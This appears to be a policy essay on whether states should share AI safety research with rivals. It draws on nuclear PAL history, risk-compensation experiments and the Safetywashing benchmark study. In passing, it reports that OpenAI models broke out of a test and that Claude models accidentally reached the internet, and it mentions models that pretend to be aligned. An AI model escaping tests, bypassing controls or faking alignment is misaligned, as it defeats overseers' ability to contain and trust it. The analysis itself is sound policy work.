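No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether companies or armies use an AI system more dangerously after it becomes safer. The closest evidence comes from a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After at least five rounds the game ended at random, and the player in front won a prize. But the winner could then lose everything. The risk of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

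Lowering the maximum is like giving both players a safety method. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report its predictions at the main setting. The last column here multiplies the two before it:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Winner's approximate risk of losing everything |
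|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 59% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 10% |

In theory, then, a moderate safety improvement makes the outcome far worse, and only a very large one brings the risk back down. But real people chose Unsafe almost equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. If they chose it half the time in both cases, lowering the maximum from 90 to 60 percent would reduce a winner's risk from 45 to 30 percent, the full benefit of the improvement. There was some sign that people chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was only 10 percent, but from the second round on the difference was not statistically significant.

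The players' choices depended more on their rivals. They were more likely to choose Unsafe after the other player had done so, and when they had fallen behind. If governments behave the same way, withholding a safety method from a rival could also be dangerous, because it might leave the rival further behind. But these patterns come from exploratory analysis, and a player's setback harmed nobody else. The result is a reason to doubt that people automatically take more risks when systems are safer, but it is weak evidence about how generals would behave.

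Pham and colleagues gave the same game to language models. In the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the level of risk, while Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to what its opponent had done. A military that took advice from such models might or might not compensate for added safety by taking more risk, depending on which model it used. But some of these choices may not reflect any weighing of risk. A small model that Pham and colleagues tested in more detail recalled the rules almost perfectly but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

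### What the rival believes about the risk

People take more risks when they think they are safer. Suppose S is really 2 but B believes it is 4. B then chooses C = 3, and the chance of no disaster is 22 percent. If A shares research that shows B the true figure, B cuts C to 1 and the chance rises to 61 percent, even though no system has become safer. If A instead shares a method that raises S to 4, together with tests that prove it, B stays at 3 because it already believed S was 4, but the chance still rises from 22 to 47 percent.

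Safety research often both makes AI systems safer and shows how dangerous they are. A method for finding faults in a model may reveal unsuspected ones and make the model's owner more cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and finds that they pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough. Research that persuaded both governments of the danger could therefore lead them to pause, even if it also made their systems somewhat safer.

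Exaggerated claims about a safety method can make disaster more likely, even if the method works. If a method raises S from 2 to 3 but B believes it has reached 6, B chooses C = 5 and the chance of no disaster falls from 61 to 19 percent. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents techniques for reading and steering a model's internal workings, acknowledges a milder form of this danger. It says the work might make people less worried about models that only pretend to be aligned, and so encourage developers or countries to "race more intensely". A laboratory that shares a method can reduce this risk by publishing the method's failures along with its successes.

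Compensation also takes time. Drivers need years to notice that their cars are safer, and an army has to retrain its commanders and rewrite its plans before it uses a weapon more boldly. Until then, the rival has safer systems and uses them as cautiously as before. For a state that fears an accident in the next year or two, that delay may matter more than the risk of heavier use in ten years. But for a drone like the Altius, which already needs only its operator's permission to attack, the delay could be very short.

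## What happened when nuclear safety technology was shared

Nobody has measured how a military behaves after a rival makes its AI safer, but the United States has several times considered making another country's nuclear weapons safer. The best-known technology in these cases is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. US officials have cited it as a precedent for sharing AI safety technology, as has the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president until 2021. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four of these cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

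### Always and never

Commanders need a nuclear weapon to always work when the president orders its use, because an enemy that thought it could paralyse the arsenal would be tempted to strike first. They also need it never to go off by accident or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps with one demand can undermine the other. For example, if junior officers may fire on their own authority, an enemy can't disarm a country by killing its leaders, but a confused officer might start a war. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, told US senators that no single balance is best, because the right one changes with technology and the threats a country faces.

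An environmental sensing device in a weapon's arming circuit protects against accidents. It blocks the circuit until the weapon has gone through the physical events of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a launch followed by the right changes in altitude. A bomb that falls off a trolley stays unarmed because it hasn't gone through those events.

The US Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) describes further precautions against fire and lightning. A barrier around the critical components keeps out stray electricity. Two switches, called stronglinks, let energy through only when they receive distinctive patterns of pulses. A person has to enter one of the patterns, and the other usually comes from a sensor that detects the weapon's proper flight path. The barrier also encloses weaklinks, which are parts that the weapon needs to explode but that fail early in an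 accident. In the handbook's example of a fuel fire, the weaklink fails at 450°F and the stronglink only at 1,100°F, so the weapon becomes inoperable long before the barrier fails. American designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any one accident.

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents unauthorized people from arming a nuclear weapon by requiring a code. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong ones. If it allowed ten attempts, a thief guessing a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right.

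The lock could also stop the weapon from working when it should. If an army has 1,000 locked weapons and each lock has a 1 percent chance of jamming, it would lose the use of about ten, which it can tolerate. But if an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, the army would lose the use of all 1,000. That danger depends less on the quality of the locks than on who holds the codes.

### Locks on American weapons in Europe

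The United States developed PALs largely because it did not fully trust its allies. By 1961 it had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe, and John F. Kennedy worried about who really controlled the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more until plans to install PALs were in progress.

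Many officers resented the implication that they could not be trusted, and feared that the locks would make the weapons less dependable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Kennedy overruled them in June 1962 with *National Security Action Memorandum No 160*, which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American troops. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

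Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from firing the weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using it without permission in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make it useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

He thought the available locks would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The last aim, he thought, would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tampered with the lock. He did not expect the locks to make the weapons less reliable. In an emergency, headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, and the weapon would be as ready to fire as before.

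Bellovin says the generals dropped their opposition to the locks when they realised that they could place locked short-range nuclear weapons closer to the front, since Soviet troops who captured one could not use it. The locks therefore had the same threshold effect as reliability research, even though they did not improve the explosion itself. Even the plan to add locks was enough to restart shipments of weapons, and in 1962 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told members of Congress that shipments would resume before anyone had installed the locks. The American stockpile in Europe peaked at about 7,300 weapons in 1971, although NATO's fear of the Soviet army explains more of that growth than the locks do.

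The safety benefit arrived more slowly. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and half of all PALs in 1981 were mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap. Bellovin also repeats a claim, denied by the US Air Force, that the launch code for American land-based missiles was once set to 00000000. Feaver considers the equipment less important than the rules for handling codes, and the rules less important than the people who apply them. Subordinates tend to find ways round cumbersome controls. A state that shares locks with a rival therefore can't assume that the rival will get the full safety benefit, even if every lock works.

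### Four attempts to help

Ding's cases differ in what the United States offered and how close the scientists on the two sides were.

| Recipient and period | What the United States shared | What it risked |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The general idea of a PAL | Helping Soviet troops to unlock captured American weapons |
| China, 1990–99 | Ways to guard and keep track of nuclear material, but not PALs | Revealing secrets about American warheads |
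| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Help with guarding sites and screening staff, but not PALs | Weapons kept at higher readiness; a breach of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Methods for protecting warheads against accidents and theft | Revealing warhead designs |

**The Soviet Union.** In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, hoping the Soviet government would install something similar. During the crisis Moscow had relied on strict orders and on storing the warheads in Cuba apart from their missiles. The Soviet Union later fitted blocking devices of its own, and Ding treats the case as a successful transfer. Bellovin, however, reports that the United States offered the technology in 1971 and that the Soviet side declined, preferring "people watching people who watched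 still other people". The military, the KGB and a political officer each helped control the weapons. Soviet engineers may have had no use for American hardware by then, but the refusal leaves it unclear how much McNaughton's speech influenced their own devices.

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. China asked for permissive action link (PAL) technology in the 1990s but did not get it. American and Chinese weapons scientists did work together from 1994 on securing nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements. This collaboration ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

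Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 the United States feared that terrorists might get hold of one. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons, including on helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment. It did not share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons, and lawyers worried that a lock built into a warhead would count. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

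The United States cooperated most extensively with Russia. An agreement of December 1994 let scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories exchange technical information on warhead safety and security, such as how to protect a warhead from fire or lightning. They discussed procedures and general techniques, but not the designs of particular weapons.

Ding finds that in all four cases, US officials judged that the benefits of helping outweighed the risks. The complexity of the technology, combined with weak contact between scientists, blocked the transfer. A listener could grasp the basic idea of a lock from one speech, but a modern PAL is integrated with the rest of the warhead's electronics. Engineers would have to explain it over many meetings, and they would need to know each other well enough to judge what they could safely say. American and Russian scientists had built that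 trust, but Americans had much less of it with Chinese or Pakistani scientists.

The Soviet case is good evidence against the view that fear of relative gains always prevents such sharing. The United States told its enemy about a way to make its weapons safer even though the two countries had just come close to nuclear war. The other three cases are harder to interpret because politics might also explain them. Russia in 1994 was poor and fairly friendly, so the United States had less reason to fear its gains. The exchange with China ended in a spying scandal, and a treaty was an obstacle to helping Pakistan. Officials also reached the same judgement about benefits and risks in all four cases, so these cases can't show what officials do when they believe a rival could turn the help into power. Cases in which officials immediately dismissed the idea of sharing would have left few records.

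Contact between scientists can outlast a change of policy. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work between 2014 and 2020 that drew on long relationships between American and Chinese experts. Part of this work dealt with nuclear and radiological terrorism, where neither state loses if the other is better protected. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, but experts still met at the centre on 28 and 29 July this year, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. If Ding is right, such meetings preserve the ability to share something complicated later, even if they produce little now.

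### Did the recipients take more risks?

A recipient might rely on better locks to keep its nuclear weapons closer to launch. The American experience in Europe shows that this can happen, and it seemed possible in Pakistan, which reportedly stored its warheads apart from their missiles in the early 2000s. If Pakistan did this partly because it feared theft or a rogue officer, locks would have given it less reason to keep them apart. In the formal model of risk compensation, a safety method does the most harm in this case.

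What the four countries did afterwards doesn't settle the matter:

- The Soviet Union kept most warheads apart from their missiles until the mid-1960s, and later had many missiles standing ready in silos. That sequence fits the fear, but the United States kept its own missiles ready too, and the Soviet Union was also acquiring missiles designed for quick launch.
- Russia's forces became less ready in the 1990s, while its scientists were learning more about warhead safety from the Americans, mainly because the government had run out of money.
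- China did not get American locks, yet its arsenal had grown to about 600 warheads by 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which thinks China may now keep a few of them mounted on missiles in peacetime.
- Pakistan did not get them either. It says it developed its own code locks, and in 2011 it tested a short-range missile for use on the battlefield.

Withholding PALs evidently did not stop China or Pakistan from moving towards higher readiness. It might have delayed them, but nobody has shown that it did. To find out whether locks affected readiness, historians would need to know when each type of weapon received one and when its readiness changed. Governments keep both dates secret.

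There is little evidence that sharing the technology helped. No country has had an unauthorised nuclear explosion, whether or not it received American help. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* concludes that nuclear security in the United States, Russia and China improved over about two decades through both independent and cooperative efforts, but it does not separate their effects.

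Higher readiness would matter most in a crisis, which is also when a PAL gives the least protection. War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards focus on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised any. Once troops in the field have the codes, for example after a first limited strike, the danger of an unauthorised launch grows. A recipient that had moved more weapons forward because it trusted its PALs would then have more weapons exposed to that danger.

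### What a lock's design gives away

Another reason for American officials to hesitate was that a rival who understood the locks might learn to defeat them. That risk depends on whether the secret needed to arm the weapon is stored in the lock. Bellovin, a computer scientist who pieced together how PALs probably work from unclassified documents, infers that it is kept outside the device. If so, taking a lock apart should reveal nothing that helps to arm the weapon, just as knowing how a good cipher works doesn't reveal the key.

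This was less true of the early models. A skilled person could bypass some of them, though with difficulty, and some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. A full explanation would have removed that protection. An environmental sensing device raises a different problem because it must recognise the flight of one particular missile. A rival could learn something about the American missile from the device's settings, but those settings would be useless in a Chinese missile. In both cases the United States could have shared the principle and let the recipient do its own engineering, which would also have answered Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch.

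Other nuclear safety measures are more closely tied to a weapon's performance. The handbook requires that if the explosive around a warhead's core goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Teaching another country to meet that standard would mean discussing how to arrange the explosive, which is also part of knowing how to build a warhead. Insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident, is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, so designers leave it out of some weapons. People who compare AI safety methods with PALs have therefore picked the nuclear safety measure that affects the weapon least.

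### Aid that frees money for arms

Even help with no military use saves the recipient money, which it could spend on weapons. Americans argued for years about whether the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, had this effect. A 1991 law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle its weapons, and Congress continued the funding for two decades. Critics argued, including in a 1996 Cato Institute paper, that every US dollar spent dismantling old Russian missiles was a dollar Russia could spend on new ones.

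American aid can free Russian money for arms only when it pays for work that Russia would otherwise have paid for itself. If the United States gives G dollars, Russia would have spent a share s of that on the same work, and Russia puts a share m of its savings into arms, then the aid adds G × s × m dollars to Russian arms spending.

| Share Russia would have paid itself (s) | Share of savings spent on arms (m) | Extra arms spending from $400 million of aid |
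|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $8 million |
| 25% | 20% | $20 million |
| 80% | 50% | $160 million |
| 100% | 100% | $400 million |

The critics' argument assumes the last row. For guarding nuclear material, s was probably low, because Russia in the early 1990s could hardly pay its guards. It was probably higher for scrapping missiles that an arms control treaty already obliged Russia to eliminate. Congress tried to keep m down by requiring the president to certify that each recipient was committed to investing substantial resources of its own in dismantlement and to forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate needs. The Pentagon also delivered much of the aid as equipment and services, which are harder to divert than cash, but this did not restrict how recipients used the money they saved.

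By 2012 the aid programme had also deactivated more than 7,600 warheads and helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan give up every warhead on their territory. Russian military spending fell steeply during the 1990s, but this doesn't prove the critics wrong, because it might have fallen further without the aid. Still, any money the programme freed mattered little compared with the weapons it eliminated.

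Sharing an AI method saves the recipient the cost of developing it. If 50 Chinese researchers, each costing $300,000 a year, would have needed a year to develop the method, China saves $15 million, or about 0.004 percent of a $400 billion defence budget. The researchers' time could matter more than the money. If they are among the country's best, they might spend that year developing better weapons instead, and nobody could tell that the shared method had freed them to do it.

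### Looking for a lock for AI

A lock on a nuclear bomb doesn't change its yield, but many AI safety methods, including human feedback and training against deceptive inputs, alter the model itself and change how well it works. An army that adopts these methods for safety therefore also gets their effect on performance.

Bellovin's advice to engineers who control access to anything is to find the one path that every use must take, and to block it. For a nuclear weapon that path is the high voltage that fires the detonators. An armed drone has a similar path, the firing circuit of its warhead. A language model has none inside it, because its knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, but a user still needs a copy of those numbers and chips to run them on. The AI methods most like a lock therefore control access from outside the model:

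| AI method | Nuclear counterpart | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| A warhead that stays inert until the drone receives a coded order | PAL | The drone chooses its target after the order |
| A warhead that arms only after launch and inside a set area | Environmental sensing device | The drone can hit the wrong target inside the area |
| Model files that only approved chips can decrypt | PAL | One unprotected copy defeats it |
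| Two people who must both approve a risky test or the release of a model | The rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon | They may not be able to tell what the model will do |

The last method needs no new technology. A second person checking the network settings might have prevented the Claude models' accidental access to the internet. Recall functions for AI weapons partly resemble permissive action links (PALs). Both enforce a commander's decision, but recall functions act after the launch, so they let the commander attack in doubtful cases.

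If the United States helped China encrypt its AI model files to protect them from thieves, the encryption would also shut out American intelligence agencies. Whether helping is worthwhile depends on whether Washington is more afraid of China's models or of what a terrorist group might do with a stolen one.

A lock prevents fewer accidents than a general reliability method, but sharing it strengthens the recipient less. In the earlier breakdown of a shared accident, ten malfunctions in state B's systems gave about a 10 percent chance of a conflict in which state A would lose 50 units, and A lost about 0.9 units by sharing a method that prevented five of the malfunctions. Suppose two of the ten begin with an unauthorized launch. A perfect lock would prevent only those two, lowering the chance of conflict to about 8 percent and saving A about 0.9 units. A doesn't have to concede anything in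 return, because the lock doesn't improve B's weapons.

The drop from ten incidents to eight lasts only if B doesn't respond as the American generals did in Europe. If B trusts the locks enough to field a quarter more weapons, the number of incidents returns to ten, and A faces the same risk from a larger force. The comparison with PALs therefore answers RAND's worry that safety methods directly improve capabilities, but not its worry that safety measures, like seatbelts, can encourage people to take more risks.

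The engineers who designed PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons, had to guard against thieves, enemy soldiers and rogue officers, but not against the weapon itself. AI developers can't assume that their systems won't bypass controls, since OpenAI's models broke out of their test. An access control that runs on the same computers as such a system has to withstand the system as well as outsiders. A switch in a drone's firing circuit that the drone's software cannot reach is much closer to the locks Kennedy ordered in 1962.

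## Which kinds of AI safety research convert most

A coded lock on a drone's warhead adds much less to an army's strength than a method that halves the drone's failure rate, although both count as safety technology. Four questions explain most of the difference, and a government can ask them of any method before sharing it with a rival:

1. **Does it prevent private accidents or shared ones?** State A benefits from fewer failures in B's systems only if those failures would also have harmed A.
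2. **Does it raise performance?** If so, B's existing weapons and products improve at once.
3. **Is fielding waiting for it?** A method that takes a weapon past its fielding threshold can give B a force it did not have.
4. **How much does sharing add to what B already has or will soon find?** If B would have the method next month anyway, A's decision matters very little.

The answers to most of these questions count against sharing the American laboratory's method. Most of the delivery drone crashes it prevents would have happened on Chinese streets rather than American ones. It also makes military drones work better, and China may be keeping some in storage until they fail less often. Only the answer to the last question might count in favour of sharing, if Chinese engineers are close to the same discovery.

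The answers fit into a rough formula for A's net gain from sharing, T × (S − P − F). T is the number of months until B would find the method alone. Per month, S is what A saves through fewer shared accidents, P is what A loses because B's existing systems perform better, and F is what A loses because B fields systems it would otherwise have held back.

Suppose a method reduces false alarms in B's missile-warning system, with S = 0.5, P = 0.1 and F = 0 in invented units. If B would need a year to find it independently, A gains 4.8 by sharing it. With the same delay, A loses 2.4 by sharing a method that brings stored drones into service, with S = 0.1, P = 0 and F = 0.3. If B would find either method within a month, the gain falls to 0.4 and the loss to 0.2. Independent discovery therefore reduces both gains and losses, but it doesn't make a harmful transfer beneficial.

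### Expert judgement on four areas

The formula leaves out what a rival might learn or do while the two sides work together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, include this in their list of four risks:

- The research may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It may advance the rival's capabilities more than the sharer's.
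- It may expose other secrets. To estimate the damage that AI-assisted hackers could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know how the grid is defended.
- It may give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

The first two risks concern whether the research can be turned into military or economic power. The other two come from the contact itself and would exist even if the research had no military or commercial use.

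Bucknall and colleagues then apply the list to four areas of research and judge that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. An inspector who confirms that figure learns little about how to build a better model, but might learn how the data centre is protected. A country that helped design the checking equipment might also build in a way to cheat. Countries could borrow some remedies from older agreements. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others would see. For AI, countries could develop the checking equipment in public and pay outsiders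 to find its flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them transfers little new knowledge. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write international standards that suit themselves.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a more capable model. Software for running tests is less risky, and the UK AI Security Institute already publishes one such package, Inspect.

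Evaluations only measure a system, but a good evaluator tries to find the most a model can do, and anyone can use the techniques for drawing out hidden abilities. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built this approach into their reasoning models.

All of this is the judgement of the 22 experts who wrote the paper, all of whom worked at North American or European institutions. Nobody counted how often joint work in each area had leaked something useful. The experts assessed the risks of each area without comparing the benefits, and they say governments need not avoid the two harder areas.

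The list includes only a passing mention that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment. For a protocol, this could matter more than anything else on the list. A well-designed procedure for testing autonomous weapons might give Chinese officials the evidence they need to approve a drone, even if the procedure contained no secrets and did nothing to improve the drone itself.

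### What Chinese and Western researchers agreed in Singapore

Researchers from both countries have endorsed a similar list. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, among them staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors would want to share for their own benefit. Examples include:

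- thresholds for unacceptable risk
- some mechanisms for verifying claims
- warnings that a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world
- records of serious incidents
- lessons about which ways of managing risk work and which fail.

Like Bucknall and colleagues, it treats techniques for drawing out more dangerous capabilities as potentially too sensitive to share.

The document compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety. The comparison works well for shared accidents, since a crash can frighten passengers away from both companies' aircraft. It works less well for military rivals, who might use shared safety research against each other, a risk Boeing and Airbus don't face.

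A second meeting in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei. It adds filters that remove material such as instructions for biological weapons from the text used to train models. It argues that filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having such material in its training data. It also cites an experiment in which a model trained on filtered text was more than ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous biology as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training.

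Even in this example, a program that recognises weapons instructions well enough to delete them could also collect them. That matters little between two states that already have weapons scientists, but it is a reason not to give everyone the most accurate filters.

The 2026 document also says that competitors often lose little or nothing by sharing much of what safety researchers learn. Yet it calls doubts about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. If so, sharing research that removes those doubts would help a rival's companies adopt agents sooner, which is a competitive loss for whoever shares it. Both statements can be true if the first applies to research such as incident records and the second to research such as methods for making agents dependable.

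The meetings do not independently confirm the judgement of Bucknall and colleagues, because the 2025 document cites their paper for its account of mutual interest and at least five people worked on both. The meetings add evidence that Chinese researchers find the list acceptable, although those researchers took part in 2025 as individuals, not as representatives of their government.

### Safety scores and general capability

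The best measurements relevant to performance come from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which studies tests rather than methods. It examines whether common safety benchmarks measure anything more than how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

The study proceeded in three steps:

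1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the single mathematical factor that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

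A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| What a high score on the safety benchmark means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
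| It recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| It copes with text altered to fool older models | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Its confidence matches how often it is right | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| It resists automatically generated attempts to bypass its safeguards | GCG | −28.4% |
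| It avoids harmful behaviour and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. How a benchmark was scored could matter as much as what it tested. Switching to the Brier score, a different measure of calibration, raised the correlation with accuracy from 20.1 to 95.5 percent, because the Brier score also rewards correct answers.

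These figures show that more capable models tend to avoid misconceptions, but that doesn't mean a method for avoiding misconceptions makes a model more capable. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of convertibility than they seem. There is separate evidence for the preference benchmark, since training on human feedback did make models much more useful. The study contains no such evidence for most of the other benchmarks.

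The figures are more useful for estimating what B would gain if A shared its research. If a property improves with capability, B will get it as its own models improve, whether or not A helps. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. Resistance to attacks on a model's safeguards did not improve with capability, so B would probably have to work on it separately and would gain more from A's research.

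The study's image recognition tests come closest to the task of a drone looking for a tank. Models that recognised ordinary photographs well also tended to recognise unusual ones well, with a correlation of 97.9 percent. But among models trained to resist deliberate manipulation, those that were more accurate on ordinary photographs tended to be less resistant to small, carefully chosen changes, with a correlation of −41.8 percent. A state that builds better recognition software can therefore expect it to cope with unusual scenery, but not with deliberate deception by an enemy. These results make resistance to manipulation look separate from capability, but in a war it would make a drone more effective.

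Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. They left out anomaly detection, hidden backdoors and transparency (which includes interpretability) because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. With only 26 models, a correlation of −28 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −60 to +10 percent. The uncertainty is greater still because many of the models came from the same few families.

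One of the researchers raised a further problem in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study. A correlation doesn't measure how much the scores differ. Suppose the weakest model scores 50 on a safety test, the strongest scores 52, and the others fall between them in order of capability. The correlation is 100 percent, but a method that added 20 points would raise the score ten times as much as the extra capability did.

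Later work has done more to extend the criticism of benchmarks than to update the correlations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and social shortcomings. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* warns of safetywashing in research on supervising very capable systems, because the same techniques could help developers build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. The correlations come from models released in 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3, and may differ for models from late 2026.

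### Would the rival find the method anyway?

When a laboratory publishes a method, it also shares it with China. A government can keep the method from Chinese engineers only by keeping it from nearly everyone, including most of the domestic researchers who might improve it or find its faults. For much safety research, deciding whether to share it with China therefore means deciding whether to publish it.

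American and Chinese researchers also work together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has remained so, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Researchers in each country also use ideas from the other. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much larger neural networks practical for everyone.

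No study seems to have measured how long safety methods take to pass between American and Chinese laboratories. The nearest evidence concerns whole models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traced the use of models that anyone can download. It found that developers in both countries adopted them at similar rates immediately after release, whichever country the models came from, and that use then kept growing for longer in China. A developer who downloads a model gets the results of its safety training at once, but not the method that produced them. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* puts the best downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the ability measured.

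Testing for dangerous capabilities seems to have spread more slowly, even though American companies publicly describe much of what they do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research that found Chinese laboratories acknowledged such tests but had not adopted them systematically. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was an exception. Its risk evaluations had moved closer to American and British ones and used some of the same methods.

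Written safety commitments, which are easier to copy than the work they promise, have also spread. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary commitments in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 12 companies worldwide that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models.

These few cases suggest that methods spread quickly when they help to sell a product, as human-feedback training did, and slowly when they mainly reveal dangers. Chinese laboratories could read about dangerous-capability tests for years but had little commercial reason to run them. If the pattern holds, B will soon get many of the methods that convert best into economic power without A's help. Joint exercises and expert visits would then help most with the methods that convert least. The pattern doesn't extend to unpublished military research,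 which B can't simply read.

The time gained by keeping a method secret depends on how likely B is to discover it independently or get it through leaks. If B has a 10 percent chance of discovering the method each month, withholding it delays B by ten months on average. If leaks and departing employees raise B's monthly chance of getting it to 20 percent, the average delay falls to five months.

RAND replies that even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. METR's task horizons double about every 129 days, so a country six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 2.7 times as long. If progress became twice as fast, the same lead would let its models handle tasks about seven times as long. P in the formula would then rise steeply over time, and the last months of a delay would be worth more to A than the first.

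But S could also rise, because a mistake by a more capable system may do more damage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower whose systems can cause a catastrophe that harms the whole world, including the leader. It assumes that the follower starts six months behind the leader and builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's speed. The follower would then take two years to match a year of the leader's safety work, and the leader would be exposed to the danger throughout. The paper also models an agreement that gives the follower the leader's safety research.

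Faster progress strengthens the case for protecting a lead in AI research, but it is a reason to share a method sooner if that method only prevents catastrophes.

### Eight kinds of research compared

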